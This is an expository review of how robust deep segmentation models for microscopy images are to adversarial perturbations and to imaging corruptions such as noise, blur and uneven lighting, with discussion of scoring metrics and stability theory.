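# Robustness of deep image segmentation to input perturbations in biomedical microscopy

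## Segmenting microscope images and scoring the result

Image segmentation divides a digital image into regions that correspond to objects. In biomedical microscopy, the objects are mostly cells, cell nuclei, and organelles such as mitochondria, and deep neural networks now do nearly all of the segmentation. The network produces a mask, which labels every pixel in the image. A segmentation model is robust to the extent that its mask stays correct when the image changes slightly. The change may be an accident of imaging, such as noise or blur, or someone may have computed it to make the mask wrong.

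Biologists usually use the mask to count cells, measure each cell's size, roundness and stain brightness, and track cells between frames in time-lapse films. Archit and Pape (2026), in *Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation*, give drug screening based on the appearance of treated cells and cell-by-cell studies of embryos as typical uses.

Of the measurements taken from a segmented image, brightness most clearly depends on where a cell's outline is drawn. In multiplexed tissue imaging, which maps dozens of proteins in one slice of tissue, a cell's protein profile is the pooled intensity of the pixels inside its mask. Bruhns, Schleicher and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of segmentation errors on downstream-analysis in highly-multiplexed tissue imaging*, shifted, rotated, scaled and sheared the masks in a dataset of about 235,000 cells from one liver cancer patient, then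 repeated the usual analyses. Moderate errors changed which cells clustered together, and larger ones led to mix-ups between closely related cell types. Because they altered masks rather than images, they tested the effects of segmentation errors but not how easily a network makes them.

Semantic segmentation labels each pixel by class, such as nucleus or background, while instance segmentation labels each pixel by the individual object it belongs to, such as nucleus 17. Jain, Shao and Hecht (2025), in *Automated detection of potential artifacts in machine learning based bio-image segmentation*, describe instance segmentation as a map from an n × n array of brightness values to an n × n array of whole numbers, where 0 means background and every other number stands for one object. A semantic mask is enough for measuring what fraction of a cell its mitochondria fill, but not for counting touching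 nuclei, because they form a single region of the class "nucleus". *Metrics reloaded* (2022) therefore recommends treating any task with touching or overlapping structures as instance segmentation.

### How three model families reach a mask

Many current models borrow from the network that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox described in *U-Net* (2015). Its contracting half runs small filters over the image and, after every second round of filtering, keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, so each step takes in more of the surroundings at a coarser resolution. Its expanding half enlarges the coarse maps and, at each step, joins them to the map from the matching step of the contracting half, which still holds the fine detail. The last layer gives every pixel one score per class, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

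Semantic segmentation labels each pixel but does not separate one cell from another. To do that, one keeps the pixels whose cell probability passes a cut-off and treats each connected patch as a cell, so the result depends on the thin strip of background between neighbours. Ronneberger and colleagues therefore penalised errors in that strip more heavily during training. They added the term 10 · exp(−(d₁ + d₂)² / 2σ²) to each pixel's weight in the training loss, where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the two nearest cells and σ is about 5 pixels. The term is about 9 in a gap two pixels wide and practically zero where the two distances add up to 20 pixels.

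The strip remained a weak point. Schmidt, Weigert and colleagues (2018), in *Cell Detection with Star-convex Polygons*, observed that a few misclassified pixels can fuse neighbouring cells in a crowded image, and they built StarDist to avoid grouping pixels. At every pixel, StarDist uses a U-Net to predict an object probability and the distances to the nucleus's edge along 32 evenly spaced directions. The object probability grows with the distance to the nearest background pixel, so it peaks near the middle of a nucleus. Joining the 32 end points gives a star-convex polygon, meaning that a straight line from the starting pixel to any point of the outline stays inside. A nucleus of 300 pixels can produce up to 300 such polygons, nearly all of them overlapping. Non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest object probability and discards the others that overlap it too much. StarDist's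 errors tend to be missed nuclei or wrong but plausible ones. Its outlines only approximate the true edge, because each polygon has just 32 corners.

Cellpose, the third family, can also segment cells too irregular for a star-convex outline. For each pixel, its network predicts an arrow pointing towards the centre of the pixel's cell and the probability that the pixel belongs to any cell. Post-processing then moves each pixel along the arrows step by step and groups the pixels that end up at the same point into one cell. In the 2025 version, Cellpose-SAM, an encoder turns patches of the image into lists of features, and a further layer expands these into one arrow per pixel (Wang, Cardoso and Wu, *Personalized Cell Segmentation*, 2026). The encoder comes from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation model trained on 11 million everyday images. Cellpose's developers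 then trained the whole network on 22,826 microscopy images containing 3.34 million annotated cells and nuclei, adding artificial noise and blur among other variations.

Archit and Pape compared recent models on 36 light-microscopy datasets, and Cellpose-SAM ranked in the top three for each of the four image types. They did not include StarDist or a plain U-Net. According to its *Models* documentation page, Cellpose has since added a second SAM-based version from June 2026, with a correction to the training for low-contrast regions, and two variants that replace SAM's encoder with DINOv3, another general-purpose image encoder.

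### Perturbations and budgets

A perturbation is any change to the image before it reaches the model. If x is the clean image, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and δ is the list of changes, the model receives x + δ. Comparing perturbations requires a limit on their size, called the budget. The budget usually caps either the largest change to any single pixel, so that |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, or the total energy, which is the sum of the squared changes, Σδᵢ².

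The two limits allow quite different perturbations. In a 256 × 256 image with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an energy of 65,536 × 0.0001, or about 6.6. The largest change is 0.01, which the eye will probably miss. An energy limit of 6.6 would also allow six black pixels to turn white while the others stay the same, but that would break any sensible limit on single pixels.

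Perturbation budgets also do not carry over well from photographs to fluorescence images, which are mostly dark. The nucleus images that Jain and colleagues used had an average brightness of about 14 out of 255. A change of 8 grey levels, which is slight in a daylight photograph, is more than half of that average.

Searches for harmful perturbations differ in how much access they have to the model. In a white-box search, the searcher can compute gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would raise the model's error, and use them to alter all the pixels at once in the most harmful direction. In a black-box search, the searcher can only submit images and see the output. Segmentation makes this distinction somewhat less clear. The post-processing in Cellpose is not differentiable, as Archit and Pape note, so gradients can be computed for the arrows but not for the finished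 cells. A white-box search therefore has to target the arrows, which may not change the cells as intended, whereas a black-box search can use the finished cells directly but needs many more trials.

### Scoring a mask

To score a mask, one compares it with a reference, usually a person's hand-drawn outlines. For a predicted region A and a reference region B, the intersection over union is

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

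the shared area divided by the combined area. The Dice score is

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

IoU and Dice both run from 0 to 1, and either can be calculated from the other using Dice = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU). For example, an IoU of 0.5 is a Dice score of 0.67. Ronneberger and colleagues reported an average IoU of 0.92 on one set of cell images and 0.78 on a harder one, where the runner-up reached 0.46.

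Computing either score over all the foreground pixels of an image together ignores whether neighbouring objects are separate. Object-level scoring starts by pairing predicted objects with reference objects. A pair whose IoU passes a chosen threshold is a true positive (TP). An unmatched predicted object is a false positive (FP), and an unmatched reference object is a false negative (FN). Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of predicted objects that are correct. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of reference objects that the model found. Object F1 is their harmonic mean, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

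Many microscopy papers instead report TP / (TP + FP + FN) and call it "average precision". *Segmentation metric misinterpretations in bioimage analysis* (Hirling, Tasnadi and colleagues, 2023) reports five different definitions of that term in the literature and recommends the older name "threat score". At a fixed threshold, and with the counts pooled in the same way, the threat score carries the same information as F1 but is lower. For example, a threat score of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67.

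### A shrinking nucleus and a merged pair

Suppose a nucleus is a disc 20 pixels wide, and a perturbation shrinks its predicted outline by one pixel all round. The prediction lies inside the reference, so the IoU is the ratio of their areas, (9/10)² = 0.81. If the outline shrinks by two pixels, the IoU is (8/10)² = 0.64. The nucleus then still counts as found at a threshold of 0.5, but it counts as one false positive and one miss at 0.75, the threshold Jain and colleagues used to select the images for their StarDist experiments. If every predicted outline in the image shrinks this much, object F1 is 1 at the lower threshold and 0 at the higher one. The cell count is still correct, but every measured area is 36% too small.

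An object's size affects its score as much as the threshold does. If a predicted mask is one pixel too small all round, the IoU is 0.93 for a nucleus 60 pixels wide but 0.56 for one 8 pixels wide. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) therefore warns against relying on IoU or Dice for very small structures, such as cells at low magnification, and recommends averaging scores separately for objects of similar size. Pooling all the pixels does not solve the problem, because large structures then dominate the score. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) illustrates this with a prediction that gets three small objects exactly right but scores lower than one that gets only the large object right.

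Suppose two of the 20-pixel nuclei, each with an area of about 314 pixels, lie side by side, and the perturbation makes the model label five background pixels between them as nucleus. The pixel-level Dice score is 2 × 628 / (628 + 633), or 0.996. But the model now predicts one region of 633 pixels, whose IoU with either nucleus is 314/633, just under 0.5. At a threshold of either 0.5 or 0.75, two correct objects have become one false positive and two misses. In an image with 100 such nuclei, ten fused pairs would leave the pixel-level Dice score at 0.999 but reduce object F1 to 0.84 and the count to 90.

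F1 gives the fused pair 0, but SEG, an object-level score used in a long-running cell-tracking competition, would give it about 0.5. SEG accepts a match when the predicted region covers more than half of the reference cell, and it lets one region match several cells. *Maximum Matching Accuracy* (Stillwagon, VandeLoo and Forest, 2026) shows the same difference between scores on a synthetic case of merged objects.

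Merged masks have misled biologists. *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, a review of methods for mapping proteins in tissue, describes an analysis of the pancreas that found "transitional" beta cells, apparently a new intermediate type. Inspection by hand showed that 94% of them were two or more cells that the software had failed to separate. Uniformly shrunken outlines would probably not have caused that mistake. The description of *OmniSegger*, a program for following bacteria through time-lapse images, notes a related weakness of IoU: drawing every cell slightly too thin can lower the average IoU as much as cutting a cell in two, but the cut cell usually needs correction by hand before the program can link it from frame to frame.

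### How the score changes the verdict

Real masks behave much like the shrinking disc. Stillwagon and colleagues took the reference masks for the test images of LIVECell, a collection of unstained living cells, and removed the outermost layer of pixels from every cell nine times in a row. The threat score at a threshold of 0.5 stayed high at first, fell sharply once most cells were below the threshold, and levelled off when only the largest cells still matched. Scores without a threshold declined smoothly. If a perturbation made outlines worse at a similarly steady rate, a plot of the threat score against its strength would suggest that the model tolerated the perturbation up to a point and then failed abruptly.

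The threshold also affects which model looks best before anyone has perturbed anything. Schmidt and colleagues tested four models on about 50 real fluorescence images of nuclei. One was Mask R-CNN, a general object detector that puts a box round each object and then segments what is inside it. Two were U-Nets, with and without an extra class for the pixels on a cell's border. Their threat scores were:

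| Model | IoU threshold 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarDist | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| U-Net with border class | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| U-Net without border class | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

StarDist ranks first at a threshold of 0.5 and last at 0.9, where its 32-cornered polygons are too coarse. The extra border class, meant to keep touching cells apart, raises the score by 0.13 at the lowest threshold but only 0.02 at the highest. Hirling and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the threshold when they rescored 2,263 entries to a 2018 nucleus segmentation contest, and they consider 0.9 too strict to be very useful in general. Stillwagon and colleagues report that the best model under their new score differed from the best under established scores in 25% to 46% of images, though this doesn't show which score is right. They concede that a score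 that weights every object equally is probably better for counting cells.

How fragile a model appears depends on the choice of score. If the counts are pooled over all the images, the StarDist row implies that roughly a fifth of the nuclei it found at 0.5 had an IoU below 0.75 on clean images, and others must have been only just above 0.75. A perturbation that moves the outlines of those others by a fraction of a pixel can push them below the threshold. The model then looks fragile when scored at 0.75, although the same masks look nearly untouched at 0.5. A pixel-level Dice score could barely change even if a perturbation fused every tenth nucleus with its neighbour. A reported drop therefore means little unless the report also gives the threshold and states whether the score counts pixels or objects, two of the details that Hirling and colleagues ask every paper to supply.

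## Why a small change to the image can change the mask

A segmentation network draws the outline between two classes where their scores are equal. Across the edge of a nucleus, the margin (the nucleus score minus the background score) usually falls over several pixels, reaching zero at the outline and turning negative outside it. If the margin falls by 1 per pixel, a perturbation that lowers it by 1 everywhere moves the outline inward by one pixel. In general, the outline moves by roughly the change in the margin divided by the margin's slope at the edge, so a small change in the scores moves the outline a long way where the slope is shallow.

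A change too faint to see can alter the scores greatly, and there are several possible explanations. One is that thousands of tiny changes add up. Another, from the mathematics of image reconstruction, is that an image does not always contain enough information to determine the answer. There is also evidence that networks learn patterns that predict the right label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. These explanations could all be true, but they lead to different expectations about which masks will fail and whether better training would help.

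### Many tiny changes add up

Early explanations of adversarial perturbations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are vulnerable because they behave so nearly linearly. Let s be the lead of "nucleus" over "background" at one pixel of the mask, and let w be its gradient, which lists how much s rises per unit of brightness added to each pixel of the image. For small changes,

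s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + Σ wᵢδᵢ.

If no pixel may change by more than ε, the most harmful perturbation changes every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of wᵢ, so every term shifts s in the same direction. The total shift is ε Σ|wᵢ|. If each pixel instead changes by ε in a random direction, most of the terms cancel, and the shift is typically about ε √(Σwᵢ²).

A 256 × 256 image has 65,536 pixels. If all the weights have the same size, their absolute values sum to 65,536 times that size and their Euclidean length is 256 times it, so the worst-case shift is 256 times the typical random shift. Suppose each weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A pixel that the network labels as nucleus with probability 0.95 has a lead of 2.94. Random changes typically move the lead by 0.026, which leaves the probability between 0.949 and 0.951. The worst-case change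 lowers the lead by 6.55, which reduces the probability to 0.03.

For a greyscale image of this size, the ratio can be at most 256. Weights drawn from a normal distribution would give a ratio of about 204. If the score depended equally on every pixel in a 64 × 64 neighbourhood and no others, the ratio would be 64.

Goodfellow and colleagues supported the linear explanation by attacking a linear model, a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing every pixel by 0.25, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A change of this size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The same method, with the gradient in place of the fixed weights, also fooled deep networks, one of which misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits. Adversarial training reduced the error rate for this kind of network to 17.9%.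 Training on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2%, as one would expect if the effects of random noise mostly cancel.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison to nonlinear classifiers. They compared the length of the shortest perturbation that changes a label with the length needed in a random direction. For an image with d pixels, the random perturbation must be longer by a factor of about √d, which is again 256 for 65,536 pixels. They also found that if a perturbation can only combine m randomly chosen patterns, the factor is √(d/m). With m at 1% of d, or about 655 patterns, the shortest such perturbation is only ten times longer than the unrestricted one.

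Their proof requires the boundary between two classes to be very flat. For random noise on an image of this size, the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side must have a radius more than 300,000 times the image's distance from the boundary. They did not show that trained networks meet this condition, but their estimates closely matched their measurements on several deep networks, all of them classifiers, which suggests that the boundaries are fairly flat in practice.

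This account has several gaps when applied to masks. The factor of 256 compares the effects of two kinds of perturbation but does not determine how large either effect is. If a network's weights were all a thousand times smaller and its lead were the same, the ratio would not change, but neither perturbation would have much effect. The arithmetic therefore does not explain why training produces gradients that are large relative to the leads.

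Each pixel in a mask also has its own score and gradient, and the same perturbation has to work for all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues noted a similar limit in classifiers with many classes, where a single perturbation usually can't align with every class's weights. Flipping all 65,536 pixels in a mask should therefore take a larger perturbation than flipping just one. But flipping only the few pixels between two touching nuclei is enough to make the cell count wrong.

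The cancellation applies to noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. A uniform brightening by ε changes the score by ε|Σwᵢ|, which ranges from zero, if positive and negative weights balance, to the full worst case, if all the weights have the same sign. Blur and uneven lighting also change neighbouring pixels together, so a network that is robust to random noise may still be sensitive to them. The factor of 256 can't be used to estimate how sensitive.

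### When the image does not settle the answer

An inverse problem is the task of working out a cause from indirect measurements of its effects. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), for example, the scanner records frequency components of an image, and software has to recover the image from them. The forward model is the known step from image to measurement. To save time, scanners often record only some of the components. If a scan records a quarter of the 65,536 components of a 256 × 256 image, the changes to the image that do not affect the measurement form a 49,152-dimensional space, called the null space or kernel of the forward model.

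Mathematicians often measure the stability of a reconstruction method Γ at a measurement y by its local Lipschitz constant:

L(Γ, y) = the supremum of ‖Γ(y′) − Γ(y)‖ / ‖y′ − y‖ over all y′ with 0 < ‖y′ − y‖ < r.

The supremum is the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds, and r is the largest distance from y considered. A constant of 5 means that a change to the measurement within that radius changes the output by at most five times as much. If the constant is infinite, the ratio has no upper limit.

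*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) traced instability to the null space. Suppose two images differ by a distance D, but their measurements differ by only η because the difference between the images lies almost entirely in the null space. If a method recovers each image with an error of at most e, its two outputs are at least D − 2e apart, so its Lipschitz constant is at least (D − 2e)/η. With D = 10, e = 1 and η = 0.01, the constant is at least 800. A method can avoid such a steep change only by recovering at least one of the images less accurately. If the measurements are identical, no method can recover both images. The argument makes no assumption about how the method works, so it applies to neural networks and older algorithms alike.

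Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, extended this work to nonlinear forward models with added noise. They showed that if the realistic images that could have produced a given measurement differ in some small detail, any method that is too stable will sometimes add the detail to an image that lacks it. They also proved an upper limit on the size of false details that a method can add if its outputs are realistic and consistent with the measurement. This limit depends on the forward model, the noise level and the set of realistic images.

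Experiments on MRI show that reconstruction can be unstable, but they do not establish that deep networks are the cause. According to the review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, Antun and colleagues found that almost undetectable changes to the scanner's measurements could produce severe artefacts in networks' reconstructions. It also describes later work in which an older method, ℓ1-norm minimisation, was sensitive too. In *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) found no conclusive evidence that deep networks are more sensitive to worst-case changes than classical methods. This is consistent with the null-space argument that the instability comes from missing measurements.

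Michael Hecht and Artur Yakimovich apply the argument to microscopy in their chapter of the *Roadmap on Deep Learning for Microscopy* by Volpe, Wählby and colleagues (2023). They describe segmentation, denoising, super-resolution and other tasks as nonlinear inverse problems, and cite a "Universal Instability Theorem" from the work of Hansen and his co-authors, including *The troublesome kernel*. They illustrate the instability with a curved surface projected onto a curved line. Points close together on the line can come from points far apart on the surface, so a little noise in the observation can cause a huge change in the answer. They are still optimistic that methods designed with the theory in mind can be made stable for the problems that matter in microscopy.

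In the journal version by Volpe, Wählby and colleagues (2026), Hecht and Yakimovich keep the argument and add a three-way trade-off between stability, performance and generalisability, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They attribute this to "recent work" without citing a specific study. They also warn that a model tested on one kind of sample, one microscope, one magnification and one preparation protocol can easily fail when any of these changes. The warning is useful, but the null-space argument may not explain such failures, because it concerns two nearby inputs with different correct answers, and a new microscope need not produce such a pair. Jain and colleagues, who include Hecht, take the same view of segmentation as Hecht and Yakimovich, and consider inverse problems a more promising explanation of adversarial perturbations than linearity.

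The argument for reconstruction applies less well to segmentation. In MRI, the forward model turns an image into a measurement by known physics. For segmentation, it would have to turn a mask into a microscope image, but thousands of images with different textures, stain levels and backgrounds share the same correct mask. The framework of Iagaru and colleagues would have to count all that variation as noise, which would make its bounds of little use. Segmentation also mostly discards information, whereas reconstruction has to supply what the scanner did not record.

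As *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) points out, if two very similar training examples belong to different classes, the output of a classifier that gets both right must change steeply between them. The same can happen when segmenting microscopy images. Suppose two neighboring nuclei have a brightness of 0.12 and the five-pixel gap between them has a brightness of 0.10. Adding 0.02 to those five pixels fills the gap and changes the correct mask from two objects to one. If each pixel also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and gaps and filled gaps are equally common, even an ideal observer who knew where to look would misjudge about 13% of such cases, and no training can remove those errors. But this doesn't explain why a model would lose a bright, isolated nucleus after a faint change, because no similar image exists in which the nucleus is absent.

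### Distance to the nearest jump

Labels create another problem for the Lipschitz constant. A mask contains whole numbers, so as an image changes gradually from one with a nucleus to one without, the mask must jump at some point. In *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, Liu and Hansen (2025) state that on a connected set of inputs, any classification function, even a perfect one, has an infinite Lipschitz constant unless it gives practically every input the same label. They argue that the Lipschitz constant is the wrong measure for classification.

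The size of a jump in the mask also depends on how the classes are numbered. Naming two classes 0 and 1000 instead of 0 and 1 makes the jump a thousand times larger without changing the task. This matters even more for instance segmentation, where the number given to each object is equally arbitrary. Suppose a program numbers 100 nuclei from the top of the image, and a perturbation adds one false speck above them. Every nucleus gets a new number, so the mask changes at about 31,400 pixels, but the outlines of the nuclei stay the same and object F1 falls only to 0.995.

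A network derives its labels from continuous scores. The Lipschitz constant of these scores is useful when combined with the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) describes this margin as wiggle room. If the list of scores has Lipschitz constant L and the margin is m, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below m/(√2·L) can change the label. The constant alone is not informative because the scores can be rescaled without changing any label, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues explain in *The Price of Robustness* (2026). For example, doubling the scores doubles both L and m, so the guarantee stays the same.

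Liu and Hansen propose measuring stability by summing, over all inputs, the distance from each input to the nearest one with a different label. They prove that for any classification function on a bounded, closed set of inputs, some neural network approximates both its labels and its stability as closely as desired. Instability is therefore not inevitable in principle, but the proof does not show how to find such a network. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* shows that for certain classification problems, training with a fixed architecture yields networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable ones exist.

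Von Berg and colleagues average the distance over the inputs that actually occur. This is more relevant to microscopy, because nearly all possible arrays of pixel values look like static. In their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, wider networks had a larger average distance and higher test accuracy. Their theory suggests that a classifier that fits its training data closely needs far more parameters than training examples to be stable.

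For masks, the distance needs a tolerance. An image with 100 nuclei, each 20 pixels wide, has more than 6,000 pixels along the outlines, where the scores are nearly tied. Almost any perturbation will flip at least one of them, but one flipped pixel doesn't matter. A more useful quantity is the smallest perturbation that merges two nuclei, deletes one, or lowers object F1 by a set amount. None of these theoretical papers measures it for a microscopy model. Jain and colleagues come closer by searching for faint polynomial patterns that change StarDist's score, though they wanted patterns that raise it.

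### Patterns that predict well and break easily

The arithmetic of many small changes doesn't explain why networks become so sensitive to them. Networks may become sensitive because relying on easily altered patterns improves their predictions. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical images contain patterns that predict the label but that a small adversarial perturbation can change to indicate another class. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images: stained tissue (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), computed tomography of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). Only the tissue images come from microscopes. The task was classification, with one label per image, and all images were 32 × 32 pixels.

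The researchers borrowed the experiment's design from earlier work on photographs. They trained a network in the usual way. For each training image that it classified correctly, they picked a class at random and searched for a perturbation of at most 4/255 per pixel that made the network choose that class. They then labeled the perturbed image with that class. To a pathologist, the resulting dataset would look like the original with the labels shuffled, because only the patterns introduced by the perturbations matched the new labels. Finally, they trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on clean images with the correct labels.

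The new network reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across the classes) of 59.24% on the tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. It also scored well above chance on the other three datasets. The fragile patterns therefore carry information about the classes.

To see what happens without them, Mouton and colleagues used adversarial training, which discourages a network from relying on anything that a small perturbation can change. They tested the results on clean images, on images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and altered contrast, and under a strong adversarial attack with the same 4/255 budget. For two of the datasets, the balanced accuracies in percent were:

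| Dataset | Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.55 | 24.89 | 0 |
| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.08 | 45.78 | 57.45 |
| OctMNIST | Standard | 82.90 | 27.72 | 0 |
| OctMNIST | Adversarial | 72.60 | 60.90 | 59.00 |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by between 2 and 12 percentage points. It improved accuracy on corrupted images for every dataset except the chest X-rays. The pattern was broadly the same with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On the tissue images, however, the adversarially trained network did worse on corrupted images than under attack, so resistance to small pixel changes only partly protected it against ordinary degradation.

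Training on the corruptions might have narrowed the gap, but Mouton and colleagues did not try it. They also tested only one type of network, on very small images, and suggest extending the work to segmentation. The result is hard to predict. A classifier can pool faint evidence from the whole image, whereas a segmentation network may need little more than the edge of a nucleus, which is plainly visible when the nucleus is well stained. Yet fluorescence images could also contain fragile clues. For instance, random variation in the number of photons grows with brightness, so graininess around a pixel is a hint that the pixel lies inside a nucleus.

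The same design could answer the question for nuclei. Researchers would perturb each image until a trained model produced the mask of a different image, train a new model on the perturbed images and their wrong masks, and test whether it could find nuclei in clean images. The difficulty would be changing a whole mask that much with a small perturbation.

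## Noise, blur and lighting: degradation that microscopes produce

A corruption is the kind of change that imaging produces, such as noise, blur, uneven lighting, a shift in contrast or stain colour, or loss of detail from file compression. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, which comes from a search for the change that harms a model most, a corruption does not depend on the model. Researchers therefore usually measure the average damage over many images rather than the worst damage that a change of limited size could do.

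Adding noise to an image of nuclei doesn't change the correct mask, so one can compare a model's masks before and after. A new cell type, however, changes the objects themselves, and a new microscope may change the pixel size, optics and camera at once. The 36 datasets that Archit and Pape used differ in all these ways. CellSAM, an adaptation of SAM to microscopy, did worse on them than the other microscopy models, but one can't tell from this comparison whether noise, cell shape or staining was responsible.

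### How each corruption arises

Nguyen, Sarron and colleagues (2026), in *Blind spatially varying PSF estimation for fluorescence microscopy*, describe how a fluorescence image forms with an equation that covers most of these corruptions:

y = Q(P(γ · A(I ⊙ x)) + n).

Here x is the clean image, with brightness from 0 to 1, and I is the pattern of illumination, which multiplies it pixel by pixel. A blurs the result. γ is the number of photons expected from a pixel of brightness 1, and P replaces each expected number with a random count. The camera adds its own noise n, and Q rounds the result to whole numbers and cuts off anything outside the camera's range. Because blur acts on the light before the noise arises, a blurred image still has noise that varies sharply from pixel to pixel, whereas blurring a finished image smooths its noise as well.

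Photon noise occurs because photons arrive at random. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore √N, which is 10 at 100 photons and about 3 at 10 photons. Doubling the ratio takes four times as much light. Strong light bleaches the dye and can injure living cells, so biologists often accept a noisy image.

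The camera's own noise does not depend on brightness, so it matters most in dim images. If its standard deviation is σ photons, it lowers the signal-to-noise ratio for a signal of N photons from √N to N/√(N + σ²). With σ = 5, the highest value Nguyen and colleagues simulated, the ratio falls from 10 to 8.9 at 100 photons and from 3.2 to 1.7 at 10 photons.

A network can average out noise more easily inside a large object than at its edge. If a faint nucleus gives 12 photons per pixel and the background gives 10, the difference of 2 is smaller than the noise in a single pixel, about 3.3. Averaging over a block of 5 × 5 pixels reduces the noise to about 0.66, so the nucleus stands out. But at the outline the block covers both nucleus and background, and it does not fit inside a mitochondrion three pixels wide. Noise will therefore tend to roughen outlines and break up thin structures before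 it hides whole nuclei.

Light from a single point in the specimen spreads over a small patch of the image, and the shape of that patch is the point spread function (PSF). In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tilted a slide of cells under a lens and used a neural network to estimate the PSF in each part of the image. With this lens, half of the light from an ideal point in perfect focus falls within a circle 238 nanometres across. The estimated PSF was about 277 nanometres wide where the cells were in focus and wider on both sides, so a single image contained both sharp and blurred cells. In thick specimens, light from above and below the focal plane also adds a haze that no two-dimensional PSF can fully describe.

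Aberrations change the PSF's shape as well as its width. Astigmatism stretches it into an ellipse, coma gives it a tail, trefoil splits it into three lobes, and spherical aberration surrounds it with rings. In *Practical Guidelines for Cell Segmentation Models Under Optical Aberrations in Microscopy*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute aberrations to imperfect or misaligned optics, a mismatch in refractive index between the objective and the sample, and uneven refraction within the sample. The effect of the mismatch grows with depth.

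Blur disrupts segmentation mainly by spreading light into the gaps between objects. If two broad nuclei of equal brightness lie five pixels apart on a black background, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels raises the middle of the gap to 21% of the nuclei's brightness, and one of 4 pixels raises it to 53%. A model that drew outlines at half the nuclei's brightness would separate them after the first blur but merge them after the second. It would hardly change its outline of a large isolated nucleus, because a symmetrical blur does not move the half-brightness point of a straight edge.

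Uneven illumination makes segmentation depend on a cell's position in the image. If a corner of the field receives half as much light as the centre, a model may miss nuclei there that it would find in the middle. Dividing the image by the illumination pattern restores the corner's brightness, but its signal-to-noise ratio stays lower by a factor of about 1.4 because it received half the photons.

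Contrast and colour also depend on specimen preparation. *A Generalized Deep Learning Pipeline for Stain-Invariant Ultrastructural Segmentation in Peripheral Nerves* (2026) describes nerve tissue prepared with three staining protocols. The varying contrast made it hard for a network to outline mitochondria consistently, because they blend into their grainy surroundings. Equalising the contrast first gave sharper outlines and steadier detection under all three protocols.

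Compression comes last, when someone saves or shares the image. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block with low precision. This can weaken faint edges and leave visible seams between the blocks.

### Networks trained at one noise level

Chai, Ba and Yang (2018) wrote in *Characterizing robustness and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks for quantitative analysis* that nobody had directly tested, for biological images, the common assumption that a properly trained network would cope with varying image conditions. They traced the mitochondria in 16 fluorescence images by hand and generated artificial images from the resulting masks, filling each mitochondrion with brightness values drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. The reference masks were therefore exact, and the researchers could control the noise and blur.

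They defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the mean brightness of the mitochondria minus that of the background, divided by the standard deviation of the background. This is stricter than the photon ratio. The faint nucleus described earlier, with 12 photons per pixel against a background of 10, has a photon ratio of 3.5 but only 0.6 by this definition.

Chai and colleagues compared a U-Net, a shallower fully convolutional network (FCN), and a conventional "active-mask" algorithm with few parameters and no neural network. When they trained and tested the networks at the same noise level, the networks' performance declined gently as noise increased. As the signal-to-noise ratio dropped from 4 to 1, the active-mask algorithm's overlap with the reference fell by 28.7%, and the networks' overlap fell by less. The U-Net was the most accurate under most conditions, though its scores declined somewhat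 faster than the FCN's.

The FCN and the U-Net both did worse when the test images were noisier than the training images. When trained at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8, both networks had on average about 90% lower overlap on images at ratios of 4 and 1 than on images at 8. When they were trained at a ratio of 4, overlap at a ratio of 1 fell by 36% for the FCN and 14% for the U-Net, and neither did worse on the cleaner images at 8.

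The collapse at a ratio of 4 can't be due to a lack of information in the image, because the same kind of network segmented those images well after training on similar ones. The networks trained on cleaner images apparently relied on something that moderate noise destroys, perhaps the smoothness of the background. Networks trained on a mixture of noise levels mostly performed as well as those trained for each level separately.

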